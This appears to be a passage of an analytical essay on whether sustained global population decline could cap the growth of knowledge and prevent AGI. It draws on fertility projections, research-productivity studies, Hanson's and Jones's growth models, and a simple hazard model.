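Few demographers project beyond 2100. Spears and colleagues did, following each age group in 236 countries in five-year steps. They used the United Nations' 2022 projections up to 2100, then moved every country's fertility gradually towards a single level and let life expectancy rise to 100. If that level is 1.2 children per woman, the rate in East Asia at the time, the population falls to one billion in 2340 and to half a billion in 2380. If it is 1.4, the population reaches one billion in 2370.

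*With a Whimper* describes scenarios in which only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, compared with the 120 billion born so far. The timing of the decline changes surprisingly little with the fertility rate. Annual births fall below ten million, about 7 percent of the present number, in 2280 at a fertility rate of 1.2 and in 2445 at 1.66, the American rate in 2020.

Spears and colleagues stress that they calculate what would follow from a given fertility rate, and they don't say how likely that rate is. They cite a probabilistic forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, which gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250 and the same chance for 2300. The median fertility rate in the forecast is 1.72 for both years, which corresponds to an η of about 0.7 percent. Geruso and Spears read this as a 90 percent chance of sustained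 depopulation. But the forecast ends in 2300, and a permanent barrier would have to last beyond then.

Spears and colleagues also worked out what happens if fertility recovers to replacement. If the recovery starts in 2125, the population eventually settles at about eight billion. If it starts in 2175, the population could settle at between two and four billion, depending on how low fertility fell first. In their central case, delaying the recovery by another 30 years makes the final population about 19 percent smaller. But even a steady population of two billion could add to knowledge without limit in Jones's model. Population decline could therefore stop AGI permanently only if there were no lasting recovery, or if the recovery came after people had lost the ability to do advanced research.

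### Why a rebound is not automatic

Geruso and Spears argue that nothing would make fertility settle at about two once the population starts to shrink, though many people assume it will. Couples decide how many children to have for reasons unconnected to the number that would keep the population steady, and nobody decides the average. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for 50 years. The economist David Weil makes a similar case in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024).

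The main historical evidence in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) is completed fertility, the number of children women have over their whole lives. In the Human Fertility Database, which collects records from countries with good statistics, completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries and has not returned to 2.1 in any of them. This central finding is quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post about the article on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics.

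The United States came closest to an exception. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20. Completed fertility rose from below replacement to above it, but it had never dropped as low as 1.9, and the annual fertility rate has since fallen to 1.6.

The absence of any recovery in the 24 countries is strong evidence that a quick recovery is unlikely, but weaker evidence about the next five centuries. Most of these countries have had low fertility for only a generation or two. They also went through many of the same changes at the same time, such as longer education and better contraception, so they are closer to one observation than to 24 separate ones. Even if nothing pulls fertility up to replacement, that doesn't mean anything holds it below, and it could rise above replacement for reasons nobody can foresee now.

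### Groups that keep having children

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the world's population will probably fall and then rise again because of "insular fertile subcultures" such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews (Haredim), who have many children and keep their distance from the surrounding culture. Simple arithmetic supports this view. There were about 378,000 Amish in 2023, and Hanson's readers put their doubling time at about twenty years. If they kept growing at that rate, they would number a billion by about 2250.

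Geruso and Spears answer that, for generations, the group's fertility must stay high and most of its children must stay in the group. For the group to grow, the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay must exceed about 2.1. A group with six children per woman can lose almost two-thirds of its children and still grow, but a group with 2.5 can lose only about one in six.

They doubt both conditions. They write that high-fertility groups used to have about six children per woman and now have about 2.5. When they divided India's population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, fertility was falling in all of them. Children also resemble their parents in family size less than the argument requires. They cite the economist Tom Vogl's finding that in populations with fertility below three, differences in family size between groups raise the average by only about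 4 percent, which would lift an average of 1.66 to 1.73. In *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues make the same case at length against models from mathematical biology in which high-fertility families must eventually dominate.

Some of Hanson's readers raised similar doubts. One cited figures suggesting that Amish growth has slowed since 2012, perhaps because of birth control. Another expected isolation to become harder as the group grows. A group of a few hundred thousand can live among people who make its medicines and buy its furniture, but a group of a billion would have to run hospitals and power stations itself.

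These objections are strong against a recovery in the next two centuries. Geruso and Spears quote simulations by another researcher, Warren, in which a small group with consistently very high fertility would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. But a recovery could still come after such a delay. An average for a whole country is also weak evidence about an unusually closed group whose children nearly all stay. The decline would be permanent only if every such group failed to sustain its growth, including groups that don't exist yet.

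A world repopulated in this way might have little interest in research, at least at first. One Haredi reader told Hanson that Haredi society, unlike the Amish, is fairly supportive of innovation. Another reader expected some Amish to break away because the only innovators left could easily make a lot of money.

### What governments have tried

Governments have had little success at raising fertility. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, which briefly raised the annual fertility rate but had no effect on the number of children women had over their lives. Geruso and Spears find the same pattern elsewhere. A baby bonus may persuade women to have their second child at 27 instead of 34, which raises the annual rate at first and lowers it later without changing how many children they have.

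Generous spending hasn't restored replacement fertility either. The Nordic countries spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States. Yet in 2019 Sweden, Denmark and the United States all had a fertility rate of 1.70, and the rates in Norway and Finland were lower. Aris reports that Singapore has committed the equivalent of 5.5 billion US dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. Singapore has fewer than 30,000 births a year, so this is over 180,000 dollars per birth, although much of it presumably goes to families with older children. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade.

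Kearney and Levine argue that modest payments don't address the main cause of low fertility, which is that successive generations have given parenthood lower priority than work, leisure and other ways of living. They think fertility will rise substantially only if the wider social and economic environment makes having children more appealing.

Coercion has worked better at reducing births than at raising them. China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign of the 1970s pressed couples to marry late, space out their children and stop at two or three. In a study summarised by the same economics blog, Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues estimate that the campaign lowered fertility by almost one child per woman, about 31 percent of the fall before 1980. Fertility was already falling, however. No government has managed a comparable increase.

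So far, governments have dealt with ageing populations and pension bills, but none has faced a population that has fallen by half and is still falling. A government in that position might spend far more or use much harsher methods, and we can infer little from the past fifty years about whether it would succeed.

### Longer lives and artificial wombs

Longer lives would postpone the decline but not stop it. Spears and colleagues found that raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 made little difference, because almost all the added years come after childbearing age. More generations would be alive at once, but each would still be smaller than the last. If the population is shrinking by 1 percent a year, it would be about 35 percent larger at any given date if everyone lived to 120 than if everyone lived to 100, so it would fall to any given size about 30 years later.

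Ending ageing altogether would greatly slow any population decline, because a population can't shrink faster than its members die. If only accidents and violence killed people, at a rate of one in a thousand per year, the population would take at least 690 years to halve even if nobody had children. The people already alive could then continue research for many centuries, but learning how to end ageing would itself take a great deal of research.

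Hanson doubts that removing the physical burden of pregnancy with artificial wombs would raise fertility much, because most of the work of raising a child comes after birth. One of his readers points out that women want slightly more children than men do, by about 0.2 on average, even though they bear nearly all the burden of pregnancy. The reader guesses that cheap artificial wombs without any stigma would add 0.1 to 0.3 to the fertility rate. The top of that range would lift a country from 1.8 to the replacement rate of 2.1, but a country at 1.5 would still be below it.

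A state could go further and raise children itself, without relying on people who want to be parents. It would need a very large number of carers in a society already short of young adults. Machines could do that work only if they could care for and teach a child for eighteen years, and building such machines would require solving much of the problem of building AGI.

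## Whether fewer people means fewer researchers and fewer ideas

A shrinking population won't have fewer researchers if the share of people who do research rises enough to compensate. In recent decades that share has risen quickly. Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021) reports that UNESCO counted 8.8 million scientists worldwide in 2018, 13.7 percent more than four years earlier. The number of scientists grew about 3.2 percent a year, while the world's population grew little more than 1 percent a year, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from a rising share and one-third from population growth.

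Rich countries show the same trend. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, finds that in the average member country, researchers rose from 0.8 percent of workers in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024. These counts include engineers and managers who design research projects. Spending on research and development has grown even faster. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that world spending grew by 4.9 percent a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, and rose from 1.71 to 1.92 percent of world output.

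### Room for more researchers

UNESCO's count of 8.8 million scientists works out to about 1,150 per million people. Some countries have several times that. In 2018, Denmark had 8,066 researchers per million people and South Korea had 7,980, according to IndexMundi's *Researchers in R&D (per million people)*. China had 1,849 in 2022, according to World Bank figures in Trading Economics' *China*, and India had about 260 in 2020, by its government's count.

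If China reached South Korea's share, it could lose three-quarters of its population and still have as many researchers as it had in 2022. If both China and India reached that share with their present populations, they would add about 20 million researchers, more than twice the world total in 2018.

The share of people who work as researchers can rise quickly, as it has in China. Chinese businesses had 126,000 researchers in 1991 and 1.54 million in 2022, according to CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. That is a twelvefold increase, while the population grew by about a fifth. By 2024 China was spending slightly more on research than the United States, $1,028 billion against $1,009 billion after adjusting for prices, according to *Discovery*, from the US government's science statistics office (NCSES).

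The OECD reports that scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up less than 2 percent of workers in India, compared with about 7 percent in its member countries. But the supply of educated people is growing worldwide. The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026) reports that the number of students in higher education has more than doubled in two decades.

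New researchers might be less able than existing ones if the most gifted people already do research. This worry is reasonable in Denmark, but less so in countries where many gifted people never get the chance to do research. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Among those with the same score, participants from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than participants from high-income countries, and their work received 56 percent fewer citations. This suggests that some mathematical talent in poor countries goes unused, and using it could make up for some of the research lost as the population shrinks.

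Research also depends more on low-fertility countries than their share of the world's population would suggest. The UN Statistics Division reports that Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes China, South Korea and Japan, accounted for 39.9 percent of world research spending in 2023, up from 34.7 percent in 2015. Growth in Indian research would have to offset losses there as well as add to the world total.

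### How long a rising share can make up for a falling population

If the share of people who are researchers keeps rising by 2 percent a year, about as fast as it did between 2014 and 2018, and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the number of researchers will still grow by 1.5 percent a year. While this continues, population decline does no visible harm to research.

The share of people who work as researchers can't rise forever. Starting from 1,150 per million, it would reach 100 percent in about 340 years. It would have to stop rising much earlier, since people also have to grow food, teach children and look after the sick. Once the share stops rising, the number of researchers shrinks at the same rate as the population.

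The table shows results for different maximum shares. The last column uses the semi-endogenous model's formula for the ceiling on knowledge, with λ = 1, β = 3 and knowledge initially growing by 1 percent a year.

| Highest share of people doing research | Years until the share stops rising | Researchers at the peak, compared with today | Years until the number is back at today's level | Ceiling on knowledge, compared with today |
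|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115% (no increase) | 0 | 1 times | 0 | 1.9 times |
| 0.8% (South Korea in 2018) | 97 | 4.3 times | 388 | 3.2 times |
| 2.5% | 154 | 10 times | 617 | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 223 | 29 times | 894 | 6.1 times |

If the share of people who do research rose worldwide to South Korea's level, the world would have more researchers than today for almost four centuries, even if the population never stopped shrinking. In total, they would do more than five times as much research as if the share had stayed the same. Because ideas get harder to find, the extra research would raise the most that knowledge could grow to only from 1.9 to 3.2 times today's level.

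Growth in knowledge would slow even while the number of researchers was still rising. In the South Korean case, knowledge growth falls from 1 percent a year to 0.57 percent by the time the share of researchers peaks. A research workforce growing by 1.5 percent a year is too slow to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

American income per person has grown by 2 percent a year since the 1950s. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones attributes about 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people doing research and only 0.3 to population growth, with most of the rest coming from better education and better use of talent. The share of people doing research would have to stop rising eventually even if the population were growing.

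### Older researchers

A shrinking population is also an older one, so its output of ideas may depend on the age at which people make discoveries. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Benjamin Jones found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. The age at which they started producing important ideas rose by about eight years, and they didn't make up for the later start by being more productive after early middle age. His explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of its field. If that continues, productive careers will get shorter however many people are born.

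Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, however, found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from first to last. Scientists produce more highly cited papers when they are young mainly because they publish more then. Each paper by an older scientist is as likely to be highly cited as one by a younger scientist.

Simple arithmetic suggests that ageing is a much smaller problem than the fall in numbers. If everyone lived to 85, about 47 percent of people in a population of constant size would be between 25 and 65. The share would be the same in a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, because a larger share of pensioners would be offset by a smaller share of children. People of working age would be somewhat older, with 45 percent of them under 45 instead of half. Even if researchers under 45 found twice as many ideas as older ones, the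 average researcher in the shrinking population would find only about 3 percent fewer.

More importantly, this loss happens once. When a population shrinks at a steady rate, its age structure eventually stops changing, while the number of people keeps falling.

The calculation assumes that young people are as inventive in an old society as in a young one, which may be wrong. James Liang, Hui Wang and Edward Lazear found in 2018 that countries with older populations have fewer entrepreneurs, even among young adults. They suggest that older workers occupy the senior positions where people learn to run a business. Something similar could happen in universities if professors stay in their posts longer, leaving fewer jobs for newcomers.

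### How much each researcher finds

Progress would slow even if the number of researchers stayed the same, if each one found less. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so the count also reflects spending on equipment and assistants.

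Their most striking case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This pace held for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year over that period.

They found similar declines almost everywhere they looked. Crop yields rose at a fairly steady rate while research on corn and soybean seeds increased more than twentyfold. Pharmaceutical companies increased their research effort ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of five. They also examined deaths from cancer and heart disease and the sales growth of individual firms. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and growth has if anything slowed. Research productivity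 halves about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

Bloom and colleagues use this decline to estimate β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find. They divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. The result for the whole economy is 3.1, the basis for the values Jones used. For computer chips it is only 0.2, because chips improved by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. Each doubling of chip density therefore made the next one about 15 percent harder, whereas doubling the productivity of the whole economy would make further growth more than eight times harder.

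The fields differ so much partly because they measure progress in different units. Doubling chip density is a much smaller achievement than doubling everything the economy can do. A single β for the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to how soon progress would slow in any particular field.

The evidence on λ, the returns to adding researchers, is weaker. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 in their main results and try 0.75 as an alternative. Their data can't easily separate λ from β. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year and knowledge by 1.3 percent, the ratio of λ to β must be about one third, but λ could be 1 with β at 3, or 0.5 with β at 1.5. Telling these cases apart would require large changes in the number of researchers that were unrelated to how promising their field was, and such changes are rare.

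Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), followed the patents of American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. The part of firms' growth unrelated to patents declined. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues have blamed research for a slowdown that had another cause, such as weaker competition. But a patent doesn't represent a fixed amount of knowledge, and a firm can get more patents by splitting the same invention into smaller parts.

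Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu accept that research productivity has declined but explain it differently. They argue that as the research workforce grew, it drew in people with less talent for research, so the average researcher became less productive even if ideas were no harder to find. On this view, if the workforce shrank, research output would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of researchers, provided that the least productive left first.

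These disagreements affect the height of the ceiling more than whether there is one, since Jones's fully endogenous model has a ceiling too.

### Countries with fewer births have not grown more slowly

The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that a smaller population harms growth. It compared countries and American regions with different birth rates over seven decades, and the result attracted a lot of attention.

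Comparing birth rates with economic growth is difficult because people may have fewer children as they get richer. Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this by using birth rates from 20 years before the growth period, since babies take about that long to reach the labour force. Their main comparison covers 107 countries. It relates births per 100 people in 1950 to growth in output per working-age adult between 1970 and 2020, among countries that started with similar incomes and similar numbers of younger and older adults.

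Countries with a birth rate one point lower in 1950 (one fewer birth per 100 people) had about 26 percent higher output per working-age adult by 2020. One point is a large difference, since the world's birth rate has fallen by only about two points since 1950, from 3.78 to 1.71. Total output was about the same in countries with low and high birth rates, so the gain per person made up for the smaller number of people.

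They found the same pattern in 722 American commuting zones, which are local labour markets. Places with a birth rate one point lower in 1940 had wage growth about 16 percent higher between 1960 and 2020, and their total earnings were no lower.

The American result is the more reliable of the two. It shrinks by half when Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, population density, region and industry mix together, but it remains clearly different from zero. The 50-year result for countries almost disappears when they add similar controls. In one of their robustness checks, the results that count all commuting zones equally match the population-weighted results in every digit for two 30-year periods, which must be a copying error.

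The estimate of no effect on total output is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 50-year comparison runs from about 22 percent lower output to 30 percent higher. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the loss of workers alone should have reduced output by about 10 percent, which is well inside that range. When they split the period into 25-year halves, the estimate is more precise and suggests that countries with lower birth rates had slightly higher output.

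They explain the result by a shortage of young workers, which gives firms more reason to invent and install machines that replace them. In countries with lower birth rates, productivity rose faster, high-tech goods made up more of exports, and a larger share of patents concerned computing and communications. But a country can raise that share by moving inventors from one kind of technology to another, without producing more ideas in total, so the patent evidence concerns the direction of research and not its volume.

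Better education is another possible explanation. In WU Vienna's *Can education compensate for population decline?*, the economist Klaus Prettner says that when women have fewer children, those children are healthier and better educated. Acemoglu and colleagues find little evidence that education explains their result. Across countries, lower birth rates were associated with slightly less schooling. In the United States, they were associated with a college-educated share about two percentage points higher, which would explain only a small part of the rise in wages.

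The study's most relevant evidence on population decline comes from deaths in the Second World War. Soldiers who died were mostly young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages, so Acemoglu and colleagues can compare losing young people with losing people of all ages. In a sample of 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 percent of the population were associated with income per person about 10 percent higher in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with income about 4 percent lower, although that estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero.

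This evidence is weak, because it covers only 31 countries and wartime destruction was concentrated in the places where most civilians died. Taken at face value, it suggests that having fewer young people relative to old ones helps, and that having fewer people overall may hurt. In a long, steady decline, the helpful effect would stop growing once the age structure stabilized, while the harmful one would continue.

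Three economists commented on the study for the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for journalists, in *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026). They disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis is and doubted that the result applies to present demographic trends, but they accepted the study as evidence that low birth rates don't necessarily bring economic losses. Prettner was the most positive about the methods, which he called very careful, but he noted that the central finding isn't entirely new. Earlier studies had found ways societies make up for fewer births, such as more people taking paid work.

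Acemoglu and colleagues caution that coming changes, especially in China, will be faster than anything in their data, and that their evidence for the role of technology is indirect. Most of the countries they studied had growing populations for most of the period, so they mainly compare faster growth with slower growth and say little about what happens when a population shrinks for generations.

### Why comparing countries cannot settle the question

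Even a perfect comparison of countries could not show whether a shrinking world population slows innovation, because ideas cross borders. Suppose new ideas from around the world raise incomes by 2 percent a year everywhere, and a country with few young workers gains an extra 1 percent a year by installing robots. If the world's population then falls and the flow of new ideas halves, incomes grow by 1 percent a year in most countries and by 2 percent in the country with the robots. That country still grows 1 percentage point faster than the others, so comparing countries would not reveal the slowdown.

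Acemoglu and colleagues' method has this property. Their equation includes a term for whatever affects all countries equally in a given period, including the world's supply of ideas. They conclude that their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That is a fair objection to a model in which each country relies only on its own inventions. Jones's model concerns the number of people producing ideas for everyone, so comparing countries can't test it.

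South Korea was able to automate its factories as its young workforce shrank because engineers in many countries had developed computers, motors and sensors. Those engineers worked in a world whose population more than tripled between 1950 and 2025. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* argues that because information travels easily, the theory that more brains produce more riches doesn't predict which country will innovate more.

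If young workers became scarce worldwide, companies would have more reason to pay for research into replacing their labour. This could keep the research share rising for longer, but it wouldn't remove the limit on that share.

### Evidence from separate worlds

A proper test of whether fewer people means fewer ideas would need several populations of different sizes that couldn't exchange ideas. Kremer pointed out in 1993 that prehistory provides something close to this. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. People in all these places had similar basic technology at the time, and they then had little or no contact with each other for about ten thousand years.

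By 1500, larger regions had developed more advanced technology than smaller ones. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming, and about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had no farming of the Eurasian kind and about 0.03 people per square kilometre. Tasmania's few thousand people had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

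Kremer also looked at the world as a whole. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes, so he used population growth as a measure of technological progress. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population should grow faster, and the figures he used fit this prediction. The population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC, when there were four million people, and the year 1, when there were 170 million. It grew by about 0.08 percent a year from then until 1750 and by about 0.5 percent a year from 1750 to 1900. The pattern ended in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow even though incomes kept rising and technology kept improving.

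Technology also causes population growth, so the two would rise together even if larger populations were no more inventive. In Kremer's model, better farming feeds more people, and more people find better farming methods. But a correlation between population and technology can't show how strong each effect is. If technology improved faster over the centuries for some other reason, such as writing or trade, population growth would have accelerated as well.

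The isolated regions are a better test in this respect, because sea level rather than technology determined their size. But there are only five, and they differed in other ways. Europe, Asia and Africa had far more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which the geographer Jared Diamond considers the main reason for their lead.

Tasmania's history is also disputed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained the loss of skills there with a model in which people learn by imitating the best toolmaker they know. Most imitations are slightly worse than the original, and a few are better. In a large group, someone usually improves on the best existing tool, but in a small one the errors accumulate. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the archaeological evidence in 2016 and concluded that population size does not explain such changes. Tool use may depend more on climate and diet;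 for example, a group that stops fishing no longer needs fishing gear.

Differences between countries, past and present, suggest that population is only one influence on the number of ideas. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract the dates and places of innovations from Wikipedia articles. In their data, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of the world's innovations through much of history, and innovations per person vary widely even among advanced economies. Wikipedia probably covers European inventions better than others, which would exaggerate the concentration. But Britain had only about 1 percent of the world's people in 1750, shortly before it started the Industrial Revolution.

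## When a halt in new ideas would rule out AGI

We can judge whether AGI lies above the ceiling on knowledge by estimating how much more progress a shrinking world would make and asking whether AGI is likely to need more than that. The inputs below are illustrative. Each calculation assumes the population shrinks at a constant rate forever, although birth rates could change many times.

### How much innovation is left

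On Overcoming Bias, Hanson derives a deadline for human-level AI from a short calculation. He ties innovation to the size of the world economy, so total innovation depends on total output over all time. He assumes that the economy will grow exponentially for another 30 years, then suddenly start shrinking exponentially forever. The shrinking economy's total output would be finite, and Hanson asks how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount.

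Let D be the number of years the growing economy takes to double, and H the number of years the shrinking one takes to halve. If both start with an output of 1 per year, the shrinking economy produces H/ln 2 in total. In T years, the growing economy produces

(D/ln 2) · (2^(T/D) − 1)

Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

The formula can be understood by adding up the economy's output over time. If output has always doubled every D years, past output adds up to D/ln 2 years of output at the present level. If output now starts to halve every H years, future output will add up to H/ln 2 years at that level. Total output therefore ends up 1 + H/D times what it was when the decline began, and each doubling of the total counts as D years of ordinary progress.

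Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average for the world economy since 1980. He sets H at the time the population would take to halve, assuming 30 years per generation.

| Fertility rate | Halving time H | Innovation after the switch | Total, with 30 years of growth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
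| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

A "year's worth" here means one year of progress in a world that keeps growing as it has since 1980. Hanson counted from late 2023, so in the middle case a shrinking world would make as much progress as a growing one would by about 2097, but it would take centuries.

Because of these figures, Hanson doubts that people will reach human-level AI in time. In another post, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he mentions success only as an "off chance".

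That pessimism doesn't follow from the formula, which gives an amount of innovation but not the amount AGI needs. The 73 years before Hanson's post go back to 1950, six years before the Dartmouth conference, where AI research is usually said to have begun. So in his middle case, the world still has more progress ahead than it made in the history of AI up to 2023.

### Objections to Hanson's estimate

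The choice of D hardly matters. Hanson notes that the economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961, and setting D to 20 years lowers the middle estimate only from 73 to 70 years.

The date of the switch matters more, because each year of delay adds a full year of innovation. Hanson admits that population may peak later than he assumed, but says such corrections can't change the answer by much. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, about 30 years later than he does. If the economy kept growing at its usual rate until then, the middle estimate would rise to just over a century. It probably wouldn't grow that fast, because population growth would slow for decades before the peak. Hanson expects his assumption of a sudden switch to overstate total output for the same reason.

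Another simplification works in the opposite direction. Hanson assumes that the economy shrinks as fast as the population from the day of the switch. But since 1980 the world economy has grown by about 2.9 percent a year, with about 1.4 percentage points coming from population growth and 1.5 from higher output per person. If innovation causes the growth in output per person, the economy would still be growing slightly when the population began to shrink by 1.2 percent a year. A version of the model that includes this effect gives 57 years' worth of innovation after the switch instead of 43. Hanson says the economy might at first shrink more slowly than the population, but he expects it to shrink faster later, as companies lose the advantages of large-scale production.

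One of Hanson's readers argued that he had cause and effect backwards, since innovation allowed the population to grow. The reader thought that with much better institutions, a population a tenth the size of today's could produce more innovation than we do now. Hanson replied, in effect, that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. If better institutions did make each unit of output ten times as innovative from the switch onwards, the 43 years' worth would become about 112. The total would still be finite, because a fixed improvement raises it without stopping the decline.

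Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample. Europe lost perhaps half its people, and the Renaissance followed. But Europe's population fell once and later recovered, whereas Hanson is considering a population that never stops shrinking.

A third objection is that innovation per person matters, not innovation per year. The reader pointed out that nobody would be worse off if everything in the universe slowed to half speed. This is a good reason not to worry about a delay, but it doesn't address a ceiling on innovation, because the number of people still to be born is also finite in Hanson's scenario.

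Some readers questioned the arithmetic. One proposed counting the years of innovation left at today's rate, with 30 before the decline plus twice the 60-year halving time, for a total of 150. For a smooth decline, the multiplier should be about 1.44 instead of 2, which makes the total 117. This total is in different units from Hanson's 73. It assumes no growth in the first 30 years, and on Hanson's scale it is about 51 years. Another reader raised the problem of duplicated ideas, which Jones represents with a λ below 1. If duplication is serious, halving the population reduces innovation by less than half, and the estimate should be higher.

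The most optimistic reader thought 73 years was enough time to develop either radical life extension or artificial wombs and robot nannies, after which fertility would no longer matter. Hanson had already warned that such inventions would have to be developed, become cheap and get past regulators before the same deadline.

### The ceiling in years of progress

The formula for the ceiling in Jones's semi-endogenous model leads to a similar estimate. If knowledge grows at g = 1 percent a year today, we can ask how many years of growth at that rate would take it to the ceiling. The answer is

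(1/(βg)) · ln(1 + βg/(λη))

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 46 years of progress away with β = 3 and λ = 1, and 65 years away with β = 2 and λ = 0.75. If it shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the figures are 65 and 92 years. In the fully endogenous model, the ceiling would be 100 years of progress away at 1 percent and 200 years away at 0.5 percent.

To compare these figures with Hanson's, we have to leave out his 30 years of growth, since Jones's population starts shrinking immediately. For the three halving times in the table, Hanson gets 28, 43 and 62 years. With β = 3 and λ = 1, Jones's formula gives 28, 43 and 61.

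They agree so closely because they are the same formula with almost the same number in it. Hanson's can be rewritten in Jones's form, with the rate at which the economy has been growing, 2.9 percent a year, in place of βg, which is 3 percent. Each number is the rate at which effort has to grow to keep progress steady. For Hanson, effort means the output of the whole economy, and for Jones it means research effort, which has to grow at that rate to keep knowledge growing by 1 percent a year.

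The match is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right. Hanson's number comes from world output and Jones's from studies of research productivity, and they are so close partly by luck. Both also assume that research effort shrinks at the same rate as the population. If the worldwide share of people doing research rose to South Korea's level and then stopped rising, and the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year, Jones's ceiling would be about 117 years of progress away instead of 65.

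The 30 years before the decline also add less progress in Jones's model unless research effort grows during them. If effort stays constant for 30 years and then shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ceiling rises only from 46 to 53 years of progress. Hanson counts the full 30 years because the economy in his model more than doubles in that time.

Suppose AGI arrives when knowledge reaches some threshold. The next table shows how long that would take for different thresholds, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

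| Progress AGI still needs, in years at today's rate | Time needed with a constant population | Time needed if the population shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 years | 32 years |
| 30 | 49 years | 67 years |
| 40 | 77 years | 148 years |
| 45 | 95 years | 305 years |
| 50 | 116 years | never |

If AGI is 20 years of progress away, population decline delays it by only five years. If it is 40 years of progress away, the delay is about 70 years. Somewhere between 45 and 50 years of progress, the delay becomes infinite and AGI becomes impossible.

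This test places AGI at a fixed point on a scale of economy-wide productivity, but AI could advance much faster or slower than the average. Picking one threshold is also misleading, because nobody knows where it is. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AGI needs less than 46 years of progress should put the chance that a decline of 1 percent a year, starting now, would prevent it at 10 percent at most.

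### The chance of never

Another approach is to start with the hazard, the yearly chance that AGI arrives. Call today's hazard h, and assume that it is proportional to research effort. If effort shrinks at rate η from now on, the hazard after t years is

h · exp(−ηt)

The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by some date depends on the hazards of all the years up to then. Over a short period, the chance of no AGI is 1 minus the hazard times the length of the period. Multiplying these chances together amounts to adding up the hazards and taking the exponential of minus the total. Over all future time the hazards add up to h/η, so

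chance that AGI never arrives = exp(−h/η)

Medical statisticians use the same equation for illnesses that never return in some patients. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) calls the share who never relapse the cure rate, and gives it in this form. It also notes an important limitation, that the distribution's hazard can only fall. This is a serious problem for AGI too, because the hazard may rise for years as AI improves, even if the number of researchers has begun to fall.

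If effort stays at today's level for 30 years before it starts to fall, those years add 30h to the total hazard, and the chance that AGI is never built becomes exp(−30h − h/η).

| Today's hazard h | Never, η = 0.5% | Never, η = 1% | Never, η = 2% | Never, η = 1%, after 30 years of steady effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 27% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 0.15% |
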